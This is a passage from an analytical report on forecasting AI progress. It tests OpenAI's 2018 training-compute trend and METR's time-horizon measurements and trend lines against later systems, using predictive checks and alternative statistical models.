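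AlphaGo Zero's training compute is also uncertain. Most of it went into simulated games that generated the system's training data. Epoch AI's current table lists only 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/250 of Carey's figure, without explaining the change, and might leave out those games. With the lower figure, training compute across the 12 systems doubles every 4.0 months. The pause remains but starts earlier, so by this count it was already under way when OpenAI published. The record in Epoch AI's table grew only from 6.6 × 10²¹ to 8.7 × 10²¹ operations between September 2016 and August 2019, then rose 36-fold by the release of GPT-3.

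### A predictive check on the trend

Another new calculation uses the 12 systems for a holdout predictive check. With a flat prior and bell-shaped noise on the logarithmic scale, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 2.4 to 5.4 months. The doubling time since 2020 falls just inside this interval. For the training compute of a new system in mid-2025, the 95 percent range extends more than 100,000-fold above and below the trend line.

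That range is so wide that almost any result would pass. The two-sided p-values are 0.36 for GPT-3, 0.15 for Minerva and 0.12 for Grok 4. This version of the check is too lenient, because the largest training run of a year should be above a line fitted to a mixture of systems. Raising the line to AlphaGo Zero's level lowers Grok 4's p-value to about 0.06, which is still not a clear rejection.

Oddly, the forecast passes the check despite being wrong by a factor of thousands. This is partly because DQN, which used about 350 times less compute than the line implies, inflates the estimated noise. But without DQN, the p-value for Grok 4 is still 0.09. Twelve points spread over about five years don't determine a slope well enough to extend it for nearly eight more. Li and Huggins warn about forecasts that pass by having very wide ranges. This forecast has the same problem, but OpenAI never published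 the range, so readers saw a doubling time with two digits and a line that looked precise.

A forecaster could therefore have seen from the 2018 data that the trend line was weak support for a forecast. Unless they had also counted AlphaGo Zero differently, though, they would have found no sign that growth would slow.

### Adding cost to the model

Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey tried to improve the forecast by asking who would pay. If compute per dollar improves tenfold every 4 to 12 years, while the largest runs grow about tenfold a year, most of the growth has to come from spending. Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and supposed that a large technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. The trend would reach that limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion could keep going for five or six. (A slip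 in Carey's formula makes these times 7 to 9 percent too long, which changes little.)

This improved on the trend line. Under Carey's assumptions, the training run that the trend implied for July 2025 would have cost at least $19 trillion, while OpenAI had put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. Anyone could therefore have ruled out the 2025 extrapolation in 2018, without waiting for new systems.

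For 2020, though, the same calculation gives a cost of $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion. That would have been a startling amount for one training run, but Amazon and Google each had annual research budgets of around $20 billion. The trend ended long before it reached Carey's limit. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3. If these are even roughly right, spending on flagship runs fell over those years, so a lack of money can't have ended the trend.

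The reason they held back is less clear. Sevilla and colleagues suggest tight budgets, the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one network across many chips, and large systems that companies kept secret. The chip shortage came too late to explain 2018 and 2019. Epoch AI suggests that early researchers had been using far less hardware than was available, so they could increase training compute quickly until runs above about 10²² operations required large dedicated clusters. This fits OpenAI's description of the early growth, but Epoch AI isn't confident in it and proposed it only after the slowdown.

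A causal model would treat training compute as spending multiplied by compute per dollar. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive systems had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A forecaster in 2018 who had known that rate and used Carey's range for hardware prices would have predicted between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations for July 2025. The recorded figure, 5.0 × 10²⁶, is just below that range. For May 2020, the same model would still have been 8 to 23 times too high. The forecaster also couldn't have known the rate, because it depended on budgets that nobody had set yet. The model would therefore still rely on an unexplained trend, in spending rather than compute.

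The revision is still worth making, because it lets a forecaster look for limits on each part separately. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together give the observed fivefold growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects these to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. If no other source of growth replaced them, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold. Chip supply is another possible limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold. Epoch AI notes that once such companies use a large share of the world's supply, they can't grow faster than it for long.

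Even an accurate forecast of a lab's budget might not predict how much compute its next training run will use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year.

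## The statistical model behind METR's time horizons

Each point in METR's trend, the best-known trend in AI abilities, is a time horizon, which researchers estimate by fitting a statistical model to one AI system's successes and failures. A time horizon is further removed from direct measurement than training compute, which is a physical quantity even when outsiders have to estimate it. The trend line is fitted to the statistical model's estimates, so errors in that model can affect the points before anyone draws the line.

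An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the system succeeds on half its attempts. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The time horizon is not how long the system can work by itself. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) points out that AI systems usually solve tasks much faster than people do.

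### From test results to a horizon

The task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours and fall into 79 families of similar problems.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures the human time for each task. Several software engineers attempt the task, and its human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, so it used an expert's estimate. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. In METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. The times are meant to represent how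 long a task would take someone new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this person to a new hire or a freelancer.

Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success p falls with the task's human time t along a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

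Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. The odds are even when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 percent horizon is h/4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.59, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve gives a 98 percent chance of success on one-minute tasks, 66 percent on four-hour tasks and 40 percent on 24-hour tasks.

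For each AI system, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The fit doesn't use release dates. To get an interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each resampled dataset.

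The intervals are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at over eight hours, so the suite had few tasks left that could show where the model stops succeeding.

### How easy tasks affect long horizons

The logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9 percent chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts a 50 percent chance. The best fit therefore has a shallower slope than it would if fitted only to the longer tasks, which tends to raise the 50 percent horizon and lower the 80 percent horizon.

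In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR showed how large this effect can be. When he replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Until March 2026, METR's code made the problem worse by penalizing steep slopes. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent.

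Barry then fitted eleven other curves to the same results. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of about 2. To compare the curves, he held out one task family at a time and scored each curve's predictions for that family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems performed best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

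The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When Barry removed the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the removed tasks included a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. All these figures are inside the published interval. Barry considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

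### Whether longer tasks are harder

Both versions of the curve assume that every doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder by the same amount. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), objected that this assumption appeared to hold only for tasks of up to a minute.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on 26 AI systems. Their baseline is Barry's shared-slope curve, which they write as:

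log odds of success = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the AI system's ability. They replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required f never to decrease, so longer tasks could not become easier, but otherwise fitted its shape to the data.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that band were about equally hard for AI systems, even though some took people up to 15 times longer than others. A tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This supports shash42's complaint for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but not for longer ones.

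To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They compared the baseline with the spline and with a more elaborate model, described below, on 12 scores. Some scores measured the predicted probabilities, and others measured the 50 and 80 percent horizons. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the revision affects the interpretation of progress in the GPT-4 era more than it affects estimates of current horizons.

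These are cross-validation scores rather than predictive checks, and they cover only tasks of lengths similar to those in the fit. Each held-out family resembles others in the fit, so the scores can't show whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat or unusually steep stretch beyond that point.

Their more elaborate model uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties together. A student who answers a question correctly gets more credit if other able students got it wrong. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each task has its own difficulty θ, and human time only helps to predict it:

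log odds of success = α − βθ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The last two terms let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and let tasks in the same family differ in similar ways.

With this model, the abilities α can be plotted directly, without converting them to hours. After rescaling, they match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion to human time is inaccurate.

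### A predictive check on repeated runs

Nguyen and Fithian also made a comparison that works as a predictive check. Its test statistic is the share of pairs of AI system and task for which all of the system's attempts at the task had the same outcome.

The baseline treats the attempts as independent. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is 43 percent when p is 0.9 and under 1 percent when p is 0.5. Nguyen and Fithian used the fitted probabilities for all the AI systems and tasks to calculate that about 60 percent of run sets should be unanimous, but 83 percent were unanimous in the real data.

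This was not a formal posterior predictive check. They used the best-fitting curves instead of a posterior, compared them with the same data used in the fit, and reported no p-value. But a rough calculation that is not in their paper shows that chance can't explain the gap. With 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, there are up to 5,928 run sets. If the baseline were right, the unanimous share would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so a gap of 23 points is more than 35 standard deviations. With only a tenth as many run sets, the gap would still be about 11 standard deviations.

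Using the same data to fit and check a model usually makes the check too lenient, but the model failed this one anyway. The check could still detect the misfit because fitting adjusts the average success rate at each task length, not how often repeated attempts agree. The check on the 5th percentile of Newcomb's light measurements worked for the same reason.

Suppose an AI system always solves half of the 12-hour tasks and never solves the other half. Its success rate at that length is 50 percent, but its repeated runs on any one task all have the same result. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can therefore produce extra agreement between runs, and the θ in the new model allows for these differences. An AI system may also have its own strengths and weaknesses, so that it reliably solves one task and fails another of equal difficulty.

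Nguyen and Fithian added a correlation parameter, ρ, to account for this second source of agreement. For each pair of AI system and task, their model draws a success probability from a beta distribution centred on the value implied by ability and difficulty. All attempts by that system at that task share the drawn probability. A larger ρ spreads the draws towards 0 and 1. If the distribution is centred on 0.5, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail from 0.8 percent to 39 percent. Barry had tried the same method with ρ fixed at 0.1.

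With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, eight attempts at one task provide about as much information as 1.8 independent attempts, so METR would learn more from new tasks than from more attempts at old ones. METR's published intervals already account for much of this correlation, because METR computes them by resampling whole families and tasks.

Revising the model after a failed check is one pass through Box's loop. Nguyen and Fithian don't report the fitted ρ or count unanimous run sets under the new model. Such a count on the same data would be a weak test, because fitting ρ makes the model match the observed agreement. A better test would use AI systems left out of the fit.

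### The dispute over 80 percent horizons

Many uses of AI need a success rate above 50 percent, so METR also publishes 80 percent horizons. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argued that these were roughly ten times too long. The post is mainly about which growth curves fit the data, but its criticism of the 80 percent horizons applies to each AI system separately.

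Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80 percent horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the AI system solves a task of average difficulty 80 percent of the time. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves a randomly chosen task 80 percent of the time.

An invented example shows why they differ. Suppose that among tasks of a given length, a third are of average difficulty, a third have 20 times better odds of success, and a third have 20 times worse odds. If the AI system solves the average tasks 80 percent of the time, it solves the easy ones 99 percent of the time and the hard ones 17 percent. Its overall success rate is 65 percent, so it reaches 80 percent overall only on shorter tasks. If it instead solves the average tasks 50 percent of the time, the easy and hard tasks balance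 exactly and its overall rate is also 50 percent, so the two 50 percent horizons agree.

METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from early 2025. Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. Moss thought that METR had calculated something close to the typical horizon, but that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice.

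METR researchers replied that their method gives something closer to a marginal figure. They don't estimate the difficulty of individual tasks, but fit the curve to all attempts at all tasks of each length. Variation in difficulty makes the average success rate fall more gradually with length, so the fitted curve has a shallower slope. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was marginal, because Moss's own model has to average explicitly over the variation in difficulty to produce a marginal figure.

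METR's reply is right on the main point. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon using the average success rate over tasks of a given length, and a curve fitted to all the attempts estimates that average directly. The curve can still have the wrong shape, but with Barry's alternative curves, the 80 percent horizons of recent systems are up to twice as high, not ten times lower.

A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, whose marginal 80 percent horizons were about double METR's for the best systems. The statistician suggested that Moss's figures were very low probably because Moss had treated every human time as exact. If the estimate of a task's time is far off, the task looks surprisingly easy or hard for its length, and Moss's model counts that error as real variation in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference.

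The 80 percent figures are still fragile. Kwa calls them "kind of an afterthought" and notes that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately. An AI system that gets better at very long tasks without getting worse at anything else can lower its 80 percent horizon, because the curve's slope flattens. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, to measure a 99 percent horizon.

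### Uncertain human times

METR's intervals also treat the human times as exact. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of AI systems near the limit of the suite.

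To estimate the effect, Barry added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested lowering Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 25 to 40 percent. Barry put little weight on the exact number, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Excluding failed human attempts can have the opposite effect, making tasks seem shorter than they are. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR's average includes only the successes. Kwa left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

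In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through to the final results. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

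Doubling times are stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate doesn't change. An error changes the growth rate only if it differs between short and long tasks, and even then the suite's wide range limits the effect on the long-run trend. Kwa puts that range at roughly 10,000-fold, or about 13.3 doublings. Suppose METR has overestimated human times for the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, with the error building up evenly in between. The true range is then 12.3 doublings, and the estimated doubling time is only 8 percent too short.

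Estimates of recent growth are more sensitive to the twofold error. If all of that error lies between 2 and 16 hours, an apparent rise of three doublings is really two. Kwa says a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, has a similar concern because most of the long tasks have no measured times. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones, and true growth is faster than it looks.

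### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

By November 2026, recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on METR's latest update. METR warns in the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that such abilities have also become harder to measure.

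AI companies have begun to publish comparable figures for their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often its coding agents finish research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

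Those figures are enough to estimate a rough in-house horizon, though the estimate is this report's, not OpenAI's. If each band is placed at its geometric midpoint and METR's logistic curve is drawn through the two October results, the 50 percent horizon is about 2.2 hours. Faisal's benchmark figure is about 18 times as long, assuming it is METR's usual 50 percent horizon and a work week is 40 hours.

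At 80 percent the gap may be wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI's report and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For matching AI systems, the extrapolated 80 percent horizons were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The two-point curve for OpenAI gives a similar 16 minutes, but only when extended well below the shortest band. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so part of Naam's gap could come from the conversion between the index and time horizons.

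Some of the difference comes from how METR and OpenAI count tasks done without help. METR leaves an AI system alone until it finishes, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in early, and the task then no longer counts as done without help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention. The estimates of how long a task takes a human also differ. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they will be shorter than METR's, which assume a newcomer, and this lowers the in-house horizon.

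Automatic scoring also makes benchmarks easier than real work. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues, and its code passed the project's own tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand and found none that the project could have accepted as is. Kwa adds that companies train AI systems heavily on tasks a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate how well the systems do on other tasks.

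The mix of tasks could account for much of the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running and serving its models. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam's comparison is good evidence against using METR's horizons to decide which jobs a company can hand over to an AI system, but it doesn't show that METR has measured its own tasks badly.

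## The time-horizon trend against later AI systems

In March 2025, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of leading AI systems' 50 percent time horizons, plotted against release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in February 2025, the horizon would reach a 167-hour work month in mid-2029 at the first rate and in spring 2027 at the second.

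METR had seen some sign of this from the start. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* says the original report noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That estimate was based on only six systems, and the headline doubling time remained seven months.

### The January 2026 revision

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR revised the task suite behind the trend, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53. This increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 AI systems. None of the 14 predated 2023, so for the full period METR combined its old estimates for early systems with its new ones for later systems.

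| Systems included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of old systems and raised those of new ones, which made recent growth look faster. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

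But the speed-up also appears in the original suite alone, where the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the early systems are excluded. For systems since 2023, changing the suite shortens the doubling time by only about a fifth. Errors in the human times are an even less likely explanation, because ErnestScribbler found that these errors change the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

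### A holdout check on three later systems

METR fitted its line by least squares, so it had no posterior predictive distribution to check. The published figures are enough for a rough holdout predictive check, which is this report's own calculation.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the release dates of METR's frontier systems, 11 of which came out before March 2025. It also quotes METR's R² of 0.98, which means the trend line accounts for 98 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. With a seven-month doubling time, those dates and that R² imply that systems scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about half a doubling. With a flat prior and normally distributed noise, the prediction for a new system is a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of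 the 11, was exactly on the line. If it was above the line, the forecast misses reported below are too small.

| AI system | Task suite | Predicted horizon, hours (95% range) | Measured horizon, hours (95% interval) | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Original | 1.6 (0.7 to 3.9) | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.7) | +0.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Revised | 1.7 (0.7 to 4.2) | 3.6 (2.0 to 8.0) | +1.1 |
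| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Original | 2.3 (0.9 to 5.6) | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Revised | 2.4 (1.0 to 6.0) | 5.3 (2.8 to 12) | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Revised | 3.1 (1.2 to 7.7) | 12 (5.3 to 66) | +2.0 |

On the original suite, the two-sided p-value is about 0.4 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Opus 4.5. At the end of 2025, a forecaster using the seven-month line had some reason to doubt it but could not clearly reject it. For Opus 4.6 the p-value is 0.008, but this wrongly assumes that the 12-hour measurement is no noisier than earlier ones. If the lower half of METR's interval is a fair guide to the extra error, the p-value rises to about 0.04.

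Picking out three strong systems after seeing their results also makes the evidence against the trend look stronger than it is. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) avoided this in *The Customer Is the Builder* by comparing the trend with every later frontier system in their data. They fitted it only to frontier systems released before coding agents arrived, which they date to February 2025. All eight later systems were above the trend line, with a median horizon 3.6 times the predicted one, or about 1.8 doublings.

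If each system were equally likely to land on either side, the probability of all eight landing on the observed side would be 1 in 256. The evidence is weaker than that because an error in the slope pushes all eight the same way, and METR tested them on largely the same tasks. Malo and colleagues reported no p-value, so theirs is a comparison with later data rather than a predictive check. They based their break on a product launch rather than the shape of METR's plot, which partly answers the worry that an analyst can see a kink and then devise a test for it.

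They also projected two trend lines forward to a time horizon of one 40-hour work week. The first, fitted to systems since 2019, reached it in November 2027. The second, fitted to systems since 2023, had a doubling time of 129 days and reached it in December 2026. According to Faisal, METR estimated in its November update that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, had about that horizon. The second line's date was therefore a few months too late, and the first line's was more than a year too late.

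### Noise near the top of the suite

The size of the miss is much less certain than its direction, because by early 2026 the strongest systems failed few of the test tasks. With the revised suite, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it was 5.5 times.

The size of the miss also depends on the choice of curve. Barry's shared-slope curve puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, which would cut the miss for that model from 2.0 doublings to 1.4 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed the same.

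The 80 percent horizons show a much smaller break, and they rely more on shorter tasks, which are plentiful in the suite. METR's figure was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70 for Opus 4.6. A seven-month doubling time predicts 46 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is 0.6 doublings too low. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that, at 80 percent, Opus 4.6 was on a straight line through OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, and another reported that some METR staff suspected noise was inflating the recent 50 percent figures. This comparison is also weak, because the 15 minutes comes from the original suite and reasonable changes to the curve can double the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6, which would increase the miss to 1.6 doublings.

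Saturation can also hide growth. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and Malo and colleagues left out any system above that. This keeps noisy estimates out of the fit, but because it removes only high ones, it can make growth look slower than it was. Their data contained no system released after April 2026, and METR says it sometimes skips releases. The November update extended the range with tasks much longer and more open-ended than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This allows METR to measure stronger systems, but it also means the 3.6-month estimate comes from a different set of tasks than the seven-month one.

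The gap has three possible sources. Time horizons really did grow faster, since the speedup appears on the original tasks alone and all eight later systems beat the old line. The revised suite also made growth look faster, by about half a doubling for GPT-5 and almost nothing for Opus 4.5. Saturation mainly makes it hard to tell how far above the line the newest systems are.

### A forecast under strain within weeks

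On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that AI systems would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best system then was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra wasn't sure whether recent growth had been faster than that trend, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

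Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If its horizon was 12 hours, seven-month doublings would take the frontier to about 35 hours by the end of December, and 3.6-month doublings to 96 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, seven-month doublings would give about 15 hours, her 20th percentile. Her median could still have come true, but only if METR had greatly overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon or growth had slowed.

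In March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it at all. Besides the 12-hour figure, she cited AI agents that had built a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, work that would have taken people weeks or months.

In November, METR reported a time horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, which was her original 80th percentile. A forecaster should expect one outcome in five to exceed her 80th percentile, so the January forecast may be an ordinary miss. The revised guess of over 100 hours may prove further off, although a stronger system could still change that before the year ends. One outcome can't show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow, and this one comes from a changed task suite.

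Cotra also doubted that the scale would keep its meaning. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months can usually be split into smaller jobs. An AI system that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length by splitting them up. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply after only a modest gain in ability. She expected this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months.

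### Curves that fit the same past

Even with the recent acceleration, the data don't determine the shape of the trend. Moss fitted four paths for ability over time to the results from METR's revised suite. In the linear path, ability rises steadily, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic path lets growth speed up, the power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating path is an S-curve with a ceiling.

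| Path | Reaches one month (95% interval) | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

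A "month" in these results is probably about 720 hours, counted around the clock, rather than a 167-hour work month. On Moss's linear path, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would reach 167 hours by September 2027, before the interval in the table begins.

Moss compared the paths by leave-one-out cross-validation and found scores within about six points of one another. The predicted success rates were also almost equally accurate. These comparisons are probably a weak test of the paths, and they are not predictive checks. In a model of this kind, the item left out is normally one AI system's result on one task. The system's other results already show its ability, so the shape of the path through time hardly matters for predicting the missing result. Holding out whole systems in order of release, as in leave-future-out cross-validation, would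 be a much stronger test, though with so few systems the answer might still be unclear.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the linear path and a slightly accelerating power law. Moss added the older systems, and the scores were even closer together, within about three points. Moss also tried a path on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so the data held almost no information about it.

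The November estimate of 3.6 months is just below Moss's interval for the linear path, 3.7 to 5.1 months. This slightly favors the accelerating paths, but the change in tasks could easily explain such a small difference.

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued the opposite, that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a simple S-curve to 15 frontier systems up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. Their curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

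Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest systems. A five-minute error is trivial for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, but about as long as GPT-4's whole horizon. The S-curve also implies a ceiling that Ge and colleagues don't discuss. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which is June 2025 here. The frontier systems on either side of that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be somewhere near 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last system in their data, and METR measured it at 289 minutes on the same suite, though with an interval that went down to 110. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval is 318 minutes, so later data ruled out the S-curve within weeks of its publication.

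Their more elaborate model multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. It put the inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before flattening. The seven-month line in the table above puts the frontier at about five hours that July, a level Opus 4.6 had probably passed in February.

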